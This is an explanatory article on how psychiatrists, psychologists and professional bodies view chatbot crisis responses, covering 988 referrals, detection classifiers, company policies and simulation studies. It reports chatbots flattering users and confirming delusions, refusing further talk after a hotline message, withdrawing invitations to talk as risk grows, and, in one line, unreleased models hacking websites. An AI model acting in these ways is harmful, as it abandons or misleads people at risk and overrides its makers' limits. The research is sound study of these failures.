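# What psychiatrists, psychologists and professional bodies say about chatbot crisis interventions

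## What chatbots do when a user seems to be in crisis

A chatbot crisis intervention is anything a chatbot or its maker does because a user seems to be in danger. The most common is a crisis referral, a message that directs the user to a hotline, an emergency service or other human help. In the United States the message usually gives the number 988, which reaches the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline by call, text or chat. Some chatbots show the number and continue the conversation. Others show it instead of a reply and refuse to discuss the subject further, which is called a "hard stop". Psychiatrists, psychologists and their professional bodies disagree about which of these helps a person at risk, and about how a chatbot should answer someone with delusions.

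Search engines have offered crisis numbers for more than a decade, as Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention*. They wrote the primer for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, universities and civil-society groups. But a search ends with a page of results, whereas people return to a chatbot before, during and after a crisis.

The best-known measure of how often users seem to be in crisis comes from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to 1.2 million people. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, uses that number in his column *Chatbot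 Safety*. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), but the company gave no new percentage. If the percentage had stayed the same, the number would be about 1.35 million.

Both numbers are uncertain. OpenAI's own systems produced the percentage, so it includes some people those systems wrongly flagged and leaves out anyone who hid what they were thinking. The company warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improved. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

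### From a message to a response

An intervention begins with distress detection, an automatic judgement that a user may be at risk, based on what they write. The judgement can come from the chatbot's own language model, which the company has trained to answer such messages in a particular way, or from a classifier, a smaller AI model that runs alongside the conversation and only sorts text. Anthropic explained in December 2025 that a classifier on Claude.ai looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's published protocol also covers people who want advice on helping someone else. A novelist or a worried friend can therefore set off the same response as a person in danger, as the company intends.

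Whoever sets the detector's sensitivity has to choose between missing more people at risk and wrongly flagging more people who are not. Because few users are at risk, even a good detector produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are at risk (OpenAI's figure of 0.15%), and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people at risk and nearly 10,000 who are not. The 90% and 1% rates are invented for illustration, but OpenAI makes the same point with a medical test for a rare disease, and accepts some false positives in order to find more of the real cases.

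Chatbots respond less reliably in long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried clear risk, but in only 86% of longer simulated conversations. The two sets of tests differ in more than length, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of length. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's later remedy, the "safety summary", which is a short factual note about earlier warning signs. The system keeps the note for a limited time and can consult it when the same person starts a new chat.

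Once the system judges that there is a risk, the product may respond in several ways, sometimes at once. It may show a banner. In Claude, the separate detection system triggers the banner, not the chatbot, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. Users can dismiss it for about two hours. The model may also change its reply. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and name a local service: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, and an international directory in most other places. The product may also interrupt the conversation. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* commits the company's chatbot, Pi, to doing this when a conversation could encourage suicidal thoughts.

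A few products now also notify another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, and decides whether to send the alert. The alert mentions that self-harm came up but doesn't include the transcript. The American Psychological Association (APA) advised on the feature, and its chief executive, Arthur Evans, endorsed it in the announcement.

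Reporters have found problems at several stages of this process. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, warned that the setup could be too hard for someone already in crisis. Parents of teenagers can receive similar notifications, but Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that those alerts had not arrived. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that cannot keep up with the volume of chats, which makes a one-hour target seem difficult to meet.

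### How the companies differ

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six companies as of February 2026. The comparison covers stated practice, which may differ from what a user encounters on a given day. Nearly all the companies offered crisis resources, but they differed on what else the chatbot would do.

When the filters on Google's Gemini found a high probability of suicide or self-harm in a prompt, it redirected the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. ChatGPT engaged more with the user, offering sympathetic replies and "grounding" exercises, which draw a frightened person's attention back to their surroundings. In one of OpenAI's sample replies, the imagined user has not mentioned suicide but has a delusion that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously and states plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then asks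 the user to name five things they can see and to breathe slowly, suggests contacting a doctor or a friend, gives the 988 number, and invites the user to keep talking.

The contrast has since narrowed. In April 2026 Google introduced a card that connects a user to a crisis hotline by call, text or chat in one touch. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) wrote in *An update on our mental health work* that the card stays available for the rest of the conversation, which implies that the conversation can continue after the card appears. They did not say how freely Gemini will then discuss suicide. Meta also committed to stop Meta AI from shutting such conversations down too abruptly, after more than 75 clinicians reviewed its answers to teenagers, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026).

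| Company | Stated practice, February 2026 | Later announcements and fuller accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | A classifier triggers a crisis banner; adults only | The banner can also link to a tool for making a safety plan |
| Google (Gemini) | Redirects to crisis resources without continuing | April 2026: one-touch hotline card that stays for the rest of the conversation |
| Meta (Llama, Meta AI) | Gives outside developers a safety classifier, which they may use or not | July 2026: Meta AI alerts parents who supervise a teenager's account, after human review |
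| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Sympathetic reply, hotline and grounding exercises | May 2026: Trusted Contact, and safety summaries that link separate chats |

The Meta row compares two different things, since Llama is a model that other firms build on and Meta AI is the company's own chatbot. Of the remaining two companies, xAI prohibited using its Grok chatbot to promote self-harm but reportedly showed crisis resources inconsistently, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's terms of use did not mention self-harm. A company's stated policy is also a poor guide to how well its chatbot responds in a crisis. Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, found that Claude provided crisis resources but often misjudged when to inform, listen or refer.

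The larger change since February is in who else is told when a user seems to be in crisis. In February, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. OpenAI had said it kept adults' cases from the police to protect their privacy, though its guidance for families allowed for sharing a teenager's information with emergency responders (OpenAI, 2025). Meta is now building a way to contact emergency services about any Meta AI user, adult or teenager, who appears to be at imminent risk. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025.

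### How clinicians handle the same moment

A clinician who hears the same words starts by asking more questions. Many use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions that lets different professionals describe severity in the same terms. Risk ranges from self-injury without any wish to die, through passive thoughts of being dead, to active thoughts of suicide, a plan, intent, preparation and an attempt. Saltz and Leibowicz note that a person can move in either direction along that range within one conversation. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, especially an earlier attempt, and most chatbots have no access to that history.

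Clinicians are not good at predicting suicide either. The primer cites Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide in the next couple of years. Insel adds that most people who die by suicide had denied suicidal intent when a clinician asked. But clinicians have a legal duty of care and a set of steps to take next, both of which chatbot companies mostly lack.

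A safety plan is a short document that a clinician and patient write together. It lists the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people to turn to, emergency contacts and steps to put dangerous items out of reach, so a hotline number alone is not a safety plan. Anthropic links to a tool from the nonprofit Koko that guides users through making a plan in about five minutes, without a clinician. Anthropic advises users to make the plan when they feel steadier.

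In a warm handoff, the helper connects the person directly to the next helper instead of only giving a number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety, but it took place in a clinic with mental health services on site, which a chatbot doesn't have. Partnership on AI's later analysis, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, still lists handoffs among the unsolved problems, partly because some users would rather keep talking to the chatbot.

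Lay people can learn a simpler routine called QPR, for "question, persuade, refer", which its supporters compare to CPR. Trainees, called "gatekeepers", may be teachers, religious leaders or friends. They ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide and has a plan, persuade them to accept help, and only then refer them to it. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) propose this role as the model for chatbots, which would ask about risk, stay with the user and perhaps rehearse a call to a crisis line. Several of them work for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for a company that sells suicide-prevention training. The primer raises the same idea as a question, and expresses doubt that a chatbot gives adequate support if it ends the conversation and displays a number.

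When hotline staff judge that a caller is in imminent danger, they may send police or an ambulance, sometimes without the caller's consent. This practice, called active rescue, can end in an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital, and the visit itself can be dangerous for members of minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that some avoid helplines for this reason, or keep quiet about how bad things are. Anthropic and OpenAI try to calm this fear on the help pages that accompany their chatbots' referrals. Anthropic tells users that calls generally stay confidential, and OpenAI tells them that a listener will try to work with the caller before involving emergency services, but neither promises that active rescue won't happen.

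Safe-messaging guidelines are advice on how to write or speak about suicide in public. Suicide-prevention organisations wrote them mainly for journalists and others who address a wide audience, drawing on research into the effects of news coverage. Under the guidelines, writers should leave out methods, avoid romanticising a death or attributing it to a single cause, and usually give a source of help, such as the hotline number at the foot of a newspaper article. A chatbot replies to one person, who has just disclosed something and can answer back, so it is not obvious how much of the advice applies.

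Clinicians are debating whether a referral helps the person who receives it. Insel calls the 988 pop-up the gold standard for a safe response but also says there are few data to suggest that it works. Clinicians are also debating how false alarms affect people who were not at risk. Most of them only have to dismiss a banner, but as companies begin to alert parents, friends and emergency services, a false alarm could also frighten a family or bring police to the door.

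## The case for stepping in: the American Psychological Association and psychiatrists who treat psychosis

The APA wants chatbots to interrupt conversations about self-harm and direct the user to human help. It took this position in November 2025, after a year of campaigning against chatbots that pose as therapists and agree with whatever the user believes. Psychiatrists who treat psychosis also worry about chatbots agreeing with users, but they want a different remedy, because someone who has a delusion and feels well may see no reason to call a hotline.

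### The complaint to the FTC

In December 2024 Arthur Evans wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, asking it to investigate chatbot companies for deceptive practices. *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*, by Harrison Dupré, reports that two lawsuits prompted the letter. Families in Florida and Texas had sued Character.AI, a site where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to, over harm to children. Some of the characters claimed to be psychologists. Evans also objected that such chatbots were not cleared as medical devices, were not covered by health-privacy law and did not have to show evidence that they worked (quoted in Harris, 2025).

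The complaint was about false claims to hold a licence, not hotline messages. Such claims clearly mislead people, so the complaint suited the regulator, which can act against a company that misleads its customers but does not decide what good clinical care is.

Character.AI replied that every chat carried a notice that the character was not a real person, with an extra warning on any character called a therapist or doctor. But when Harrison Dupré tried a popular therapist character, it claimed to be human and licensed. Dozens of other characters advertised expertise in suicide prevention or crisis intervention, with no sign that an expert had helped to make them. The complaint is relevant to crisis referrals because a user in danger could mistake such a character for the human help that a referral is meant to provide.

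Evans presented the argument to an FTC panel in February 2025. The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, covers the presentation. Evans warned that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists reinforce a user's thinking where a therapist would challenge it, and that this could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. Evans told the Times that the algorithms were "antithetical to what a trained clinician would do", and Becker's Behavioral Health repeated the remark in *Psychologists sound alarm over AI ‘therapists’*.

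In June 2025, the APA published an advisory on AI and adolescents that asked for healthy boundaries between teenagers and chatbots that simulate human relationships. The same month, consumer groups took the impersonation complaint to every state's attorney general and mental health licensing boards, as well as to the FTC, in the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025).

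The FTC has mostly responded by gathering information. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children and teenagers. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had pressed for the study after reports of alarming conversations with young users. The FTC used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose, and it does not seem to have published any results.

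*Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), which the FTC gave to a Senate committee in April, also doesn't mention therapist bots among its cases of AI-related deception. Most of those cases concern get-rich schemes. The closest case is DoNotPay, a company that sold a "robot lawyer". The FTC barred it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence to support the claim, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a company that advertises a robot psychologist.

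Characters that users create are a harder case. When the FTC dropped an earlier order against the AI writing service Rytr in December 2025, it reasoned that a company is responsible for giving others the means to deceive only if it knew, or had reason to know, that they would. Character.AI could try that defence, but it would struggle to claim it didn't know after two lawsuits and a letter from the APA.

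In its latest step, in October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas on other matters: security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The subpoenas came after unreleased models had hacked websites. Curi (2026) reported them in *Scoop*, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed them in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

### The November 2025 advisory

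The American Psychological Association (APA) set out its views on crisis responses in its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). The advisory covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT and "wellness apps", which companies build for emotional support without claiming to treat an illness. The APA wrote it with a panel of 15 experts, most of them academic psychologists.

The APA says chatbots' ability to handle a user in crisis is "limited and unpredictable", and that relying on an app alone in an emergency can be dangerous. Chatbots work mainly from words, so they can miss the tone of voice and facial expressions that a clinician would notice. They also tend to agree with and flatter the user (sycophancy), which the APA contrasts with clinicians' training in when to support a patient and when to challenge one.

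The APA makes its strongest demand on developers in the advisory's passage about emotional dependence. It says they must build safeguards to "detect and interrupt harmful conversations", such as those about self-harm or disordered eating, and involve psychologists throughout the design. The APA does not define "interrupt". A hard stop would qualify, and arguably so would a reply that drops the subject and asks the user directly about their safety. This ambiguity matters because critics of the hard stop say it abandons people.

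In the same passage, the APA asks developers to limit a chatbot's memory so that users are less likely to feel they have a continuous relationship with it. This is hard to reconcile with using earlier chats to detect distress, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. A developer who wanted to follow the APA's advice on both memory and distress detection would have to keep records of signs of danger and discard most of the rest.

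Third, the APA demands that every app have a tested procedure for when it detects a risk of suicide or other imminent harm. The procedure must refer users to services run by humans, such as 988, and give clear contact details immediately. The APA cites no study for this demand, though its document has more than 70 references. It also lists the proper role of AI in crisis care, and the "absolute limits" of that role, among the questions researchers still have to answer.

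The referral is therefore easy to defend as a precaution. If nobody can predict how a chatbot will handle a suicidal user, every further reply carries a risk. A phone number takes up one line and lets the user reach a trained person. A developer would take a larger risk by waiting for proof before showing the number.

This reasoning supports displaying the number. It supports ending the conversation only if the user then contacts someone, which trials of crisis referrals would need to test. The APA notes that some young people and other vulnerable users may have no other private or psychologically safe outlet because of stigma or an unsafe home. Ending the conversation could be more dangerous for them than continuing it, and the advisory gives no separate advice for that case.

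### What practitioners report

The APA followed the advisory with a survey of psychologists, which it published in June 2026 in *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. More than three-quarters had patients who talked in therapy about using AI for their mental health, and 35% had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. Nearly all (97%) agreed that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviour or delusional beliefs, and 89% agreed that they may inadvertently encourage self-harm.

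Those two figures measure opinion about what might happen, and few cautious clinicians would deny the possibility. What psychologists had noticed in their own patients is more informative. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, 36% saw some dependence, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy ways of coping. The 15% is a share of psychologists, so it doesn't show how many patients were affected.

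The survey's response rate was also low. The APA emailed 22,455 licensed psychologists, of whom 19,727 remained after it removed duplicates and addresses that bounced, and 1,242 of those (6.3%) replied (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*). Psychologists with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The survey leaves out everyone who talks to a chatbot and never sees a psychologist, the group that most worries the APA.

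Even so, the psychologists who replied were less hostile to chatbots than the headline figures suggest. Just over half were comfortable with some of their patients using one, and 40% were optimistic that chatbots will be able to help when no professional is available. A crisis referral may fail in that situation, so a sizeable minority of the APA's profession sees some role for the chatbot beyond giving out a crisis line number.

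The American Psychiatric Association, a separate body that represents medical doctors, surveyed its members in January 2026, and more than 2,000 practising psychiatrists in the United States and Canada took part. Of these, 86% supported evidence-based standards for AI mental health apps, 78% supported age restrictions for chatbots and 77% wanted the US Food and Drug Administration to clear apps that offer therapy (American Psychiatric Association, 2026). Another question found that 23% were uncertain about the balance of risks and benefits. These views concern who should regulate the products and do not settle what a chatbot should do when a user mentions suicide.

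The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* accepts that ChatGPT and Gemini can help by referring people to mental health resources, but urges caution with less popular chatbots and rules out chatbots as a replacement for therapy or crisis services. This is close to the APA's position, but usefully adds that the quality of a referral depends on the product.

### Psychosis and the agreeable chatbot

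Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It often includes delusions, which are false beliefs a person keeps despite the evidence, and may include hallucinations or disordered speech. "AI psychosis" is an informal name, not a diagnosis, for delusions that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use.

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), brought the term to wide attention in August 2025 by reporting that 12 patients had needed hospital care that year after losing touch with reality in connection with AI. Sakata describes the chatbot as a mirror. A healthy mind makes a guess about the world, checks it and corrects it. In psychosis this correction fails, and a chatbot that repeats the person's ideas back to them in more fluent language makes it more likely to keep failing.

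Sakata does not think AI was the sole cause in these cases, which also involved factors such as lost sleep, drug use or an existing mood disorder. Twelve patients from one psychiatrist's practice cannot show how common the problem is. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania gives some idea of scale, but it does not separate people who became ill before using a chatbot from those who became ill afterwards.

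Other psychiatrists at UCSF, led by Joseph Pierre, published a detailed case report later in 2025. The patient was a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been sleeping badly and was taking prescribed stimulants. The psychiatrists had her chat logs, which most such accounts lack, and found that the chatbot had validated and encouraged the belief. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. Her psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted the stimulants and kept using chatbots heavily.

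The logs are good evidence that the chatbot agreed with her, but much weaker evidence that its agreement made her ill, because lack of sleep and stimulants can each contribute to psychosis. The paper calls this a "chicken and egg" problem, since heavy chatbot use might set off an episode, or a person who is already developing one might start using a chatbot heavily. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist who studies psychosis, goes further in remarks quoted by the National Academy of Medicine. He warns that anyone who enters unusual or depressive ideas into a chatbot risks having them get worse, though the published cases do not yet show that the risk extends to everyone.

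Whichever came first, the proposed remedy is the same, and it is not a hotline number. The harm builds up over many messages, any one of which may look friendly and harmless, before the user mentions danger, if they ever do. A system that checks for suicidal thoughts would find nothing, because the user may be elated or convinced they have made a great discovery. A person who believes they have reached a dead brother has no reason to think 988 is meant for them.

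Clinicians faced with a delusion try to take the person's fear or excitement seriously without agreeing with the belief behind it, an approach the literature calls "non-collusive empathy". They also avoid contradicting the belief bluntly, since that can lose them the patient's trust. "Therapy naturally involves gentle friction," the APA's Mitch Prinstein says in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, and products designed to keep people using them tend to remove that friction.

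Sakata proposes a second system that would monitor the conversation and prompt a reality check when it drifted away from reality. This is a crisis intervention in the broad sense, but it would have to act much earlier than a crisis referral and change what the chatbot writes. Many practitioners are impatient for something like this. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, which covers about 95 people, those who gave free-text answers overwhelmingly wanted action over more debate, though many who wanted strict rules also welcomed the access to help that AI offers.

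### Distress inside a delusion

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study, is the most direct test of the psychiatrists' argument. It drew on 40 real cases of chatbot-reinforced delusion to create 30 fictional users. Each user believed that an AI was sentient or godlike, was emotionally dependent on one, or believed they had received a spiritual revelation. A language model played these users in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots. The users became more distressed as the conversations went on, and in the last four turns they disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone.

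The study is valuable because every fictional user also appeared in a matching conversation with the same distress but no delusion, so any difference in the replies should come from the delusion. Across 4,200 conversations, an AI judge scored whether each reply confirmed the delusion and, separately, whether it directed the user to professional or social support. The judge's safety scores agreed well with those of human raters.

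| Chatbot | Replies that confirmed the delusion | Directing users to support, compared with distress alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 | Under 5% | More often |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% | More often |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-30B | 53–61% | Less often |

The small models directed users to support much less often when the user had a delusion as well as distress. In the last four turns, OLMo did so at least once in 66% of conversations about distress alone, but in only 22% when the user also had a delusion. For Qwen, the figures were 37% and 11%. Both models still detected the distress. When Aquilina and colleagues had each model rate the user's state before replying, it rated distress as moderate in at least 88% of these late messages, with or without a delusion.

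The middle row of the table best supports the psychiatrists' case. Llama-3.3-70B referred users with delusions to help more often than it referred other distressed users, but it still confirmed the delusion in two out of five replies. A company that counted only referrals would have judged the model successful.

In the delusional conversations, chatbots were also less likely to suggest help the longer they had accepted the user's premise (a correlation of −0.44). In the conversations without a delusion, accepting the premise was associated with slightly more referrals. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that each message a chatbot leaves unchallenged makes the next one harder to challenge, though a correlation cannot establish that.

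The result is reassuring for the best-known chatbots, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 almost never fell into the pattern. However, Claude was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, so it managed the non-collusive half of non-collusive empathy better than the empathy. The failures came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and build into a companion app. The simulation also leaves out persecutory delusions, and its 16 turns are few compared with the weeks of conversation in real cases. Simulated users also can't show whether a safer reply would have helped a real person get better.

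Aquilina and colleagues also tested fixes on the four open-weight models. Having the model assess the user's distress before each reply cut the odds of a more harmful reply to about a third when there was no delusion, but didn't help when there was one. Agreement with delusions fell significantly only when the model first judged whether the user was delusional and then wrote itself guidance on how to respond.

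That is roughly Sakata's second system, except that the chatbot was monitoring itself, and its usefulness depends on how well it judges who is deluded. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who were distressed but not delusional. In a real product, that error would prompt a reality check for someone who was only grieving or afraid.

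## The case against referrals that end the conversation

Some people tell a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide because they do not want to tell a person. If the chatbot gives a standard message and a phone number, then refuses to discuss the subject further, they may feel dismissed, decide that speaking up was a mistake, and lose the only conversation they were willing to have. This is the main clinical argument against ending the conversation with a referral, and it is consistent with everything the APA says about how unpredictable chatbots are.

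Saltz and Leibowicz write that a chatbot which could have helped but cuts off the conversation is "effectively abandoning a user in a moment of crisis", and that this may itself be a harm. They note that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. To get treatment, a person has to recognise the problem, disclose it, get a referral and then access care, and people drop out at every step. Someone who tells a chatbot they are in crisis has arguably already recognised the problem and disclosed it. A chatbot that replies "Call 988" gives them a referral but leaves them to access care alone, without a safety plan.

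They also quote McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), who expected chatbots to meet suicidal users routinely and wrote in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* that hard stops limit the interaction "in a way that could be taken as a missed opportunity". In the same sentence, McBain and colleagues conceded that the referrals may be beneficial.

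McBain and colleagues' own experiment gives the remark some support. In mid-2024 they gave three chatbots a training exercise for mental health professionals, with 24 remarks by an imaginary patient and two possible replies to each. The chatbots rated how appropriate each reply was, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of suicide experts. ChatGPT did about as well as counsellors with a master's degree, Claude did better than professionals who had just finished suicide-intervention training, and Gemini did about as well as untrained school staff. All three rated poor replies too highly, and the researchers warn that rating replies is different from holding a conversation.

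### A model that stopped inviting people to talk

Research in clinical settings has found that asking people about suicide does not put the idea in their heads and may make such thoughts less likely, which gives clinicians a further reason to keep talking. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites this research and tests whether a chatbot would keep the subject open as a user disclosed more and more.

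The researchers began with seven risk factors from a large review: a diagnosis of depression, hopelessness, stressful life events, a stay in a psychiatric hospital, self-harm without any wish to die, past suicidal thoughts and a past suicide attempt. They turned each into a short statement and arranged the statements in a different random order for each of five fictional clients. In sessions of about 90 minutes, the clients were played by 43 volunteers, 40 of them mental health professionals and three trainees. Nearly nine in ten of the volunteers had treated someone with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past year.

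The volunteers reworded each statement and sent it to OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before sending the next statement, they marked whether the reply named the danger, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource such as a hotline, and invited the client to say more about the risk. They marked 829 replies in all.

The model almost always showed empathy and encouraged the client to find support, but it gave a specific resource in 41% of replies and invited further talk in only 14%. Invitations became rarer as the client made more disclosures. For a client who disclosed self-harm without a wish to die, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% if the disclosure was the first message and 0.8% if it was the seventh.

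Over the same seven messages, the odds that the model's replies named the danger rose by 62% roughly every two turns. So the model seems to have detected the growing risk even as its questions about it became less common. Judd and colleagues call this withdrawal, and argue that people who turned to a chatbot to avoid stigma may take it as further stigma.

OLMo never ended a conversation, so the experiment measured something milder than that. The volunteers were also told to ignore the replies and move on to the next statement, which real users would not do. Judd and colleagues tested one model, released in April 2025, and only five of the 5,040 possible orders of disclosure. Nobody at risk read the replies, so the study cannot show whether a real user would have felt dismissed.

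Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, applied the same five tests to six commercial chatbots from that period, using single messages about suicide and other emergencies. Claude and Grok invited the user to continue in most replies, while ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama never did. When one message announced an intention to die, ChatGPT replied sympathetically but said it could not offer the support the user needed, and recommended talking to someone else without giving a number. Grok asked the user two questions and gave no number either. Grok gave no specific resource in any of the replies the researchers examined, so a chatbot that keeps talking isn't necessarily safer.

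### How people react to being turned away

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of chatbots declining to engage. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), the users' ratings averaged 3.64 and the professionals' 4.07. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) higher than the immediate ones (3.49), so they apparently expected some of the harm to fade.

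These averages are close to the middle of the scale, which is milder than the word "abandonment" suggests. The survey was small, and only 13 of the users had themselves been refused. Tang and colleagues also took their examples from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly post about bad experiences, so the ratings may be too low.

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. A third feared that other people would judge them, about as many had no professional or friend available, and a quarter did not want to be a burden. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept suggesting it. One grew frustrated with a chatbot that "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep.

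But 60% took a step that clinicians would encourage: 22% used a coping exercise the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One respondent called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" to the morning, when they could phone a therapist.

Some of these people might have called a friend anyway, so it is hard to know how much the chatbots helped. Nearly four in five were satisfied with the conversation, so the survey probably missed many people who stopped using chatbots after a bad one. Only four described active suicidal thoughts. A suicide hotline may not have been the obvious next step for most of the others, so the absence of calls is less damning than it looks.

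### What the critics want instead

Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates, who saw the chatbot's job as getting the person ready to talk to someone else. In what the researchers call a "bridge conversation", the chatbot helps the user think of one person to contact, work out what to say and practise saying it. One interviewee had designed an online quiz for people half-considering getting tested for sexually transmitted diseases. Each question taught them something and moved them closer to visiting a clinic, and she thought a chatbot could work similarly.

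Ajmani and colleagues' proposal resembles the gatekeeper role that Kaveladze and colleagues propose, but it is not independent support, because Kaveladze and several co-authors worked on both papers. Ajmani and colleagues want to keep referrals as one option among several, and they add that a bridge conversation may be unsuitable for someone who needs help immediately.

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told the psychiatrist Allen Frances in an interview that a chatbot's response should depend on how urgent the crisis is (*Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances, 2025). Whiteside runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit and has had suicidal thoughts herself. The chatbot she describes would first work out whether the person is planning to act today or has thoughts that come and go. In an acute crisis, it would offer to connect the person to 988 and stay with them during the call, suggesting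 ways to calm down. The greater the distress, the more firmly it would steer the person towards other people, and it would keep repeating that it is a machine.

Whiteside reasons that an intense suicidal crisis is usually short. People in crisis want relief, see only one way to get it, and do not realise that they may feel different within hours. A chatbot that helps someone through the next ten minutes may therefore do a lot of good, and those minutes are the worst time for it to end the conversation. Her plan depends on the chatbot judging urgency correctly, which is difficult even for clinicians.

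Whiteside does ask for "hard stops", but she means that a chatbot should never encourage self-harm, romanticise suicide or give advice on methods, not that it should end the conversation. Frances is more hostile to chatbots and has argued elsewhere that they "should be contraindicated for suicidal patients", because they tend to validate whatever the patient thinks. On that view, the conversation itself is dangerous, so quickly referring the person to human help looks sensible.

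Frances's remark appears in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), an essay by Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specialises in suicide. By December 2025 public reports had linked 11 suicides to chatbot use, though Freedenthal adds that a link does not prove that chatbots caused them. Many other people say that a chatbot kept them alive. In one study, 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. Nobody knows how many people chatbots help or harm.

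Freedenthal would rather people talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, provided it can learn not to encourage or assist suicide. Freedenthal argues that refusing to discuss suicide encourages secrecy and can feel like rejection to someone who has just worked up the nerve to mention it. A reader describes a similar experience in a comment under the essay. The reader used to confide in a wife, who left, then in relatives, who called the police, and finally tried Gemini, which offered only a hotline.

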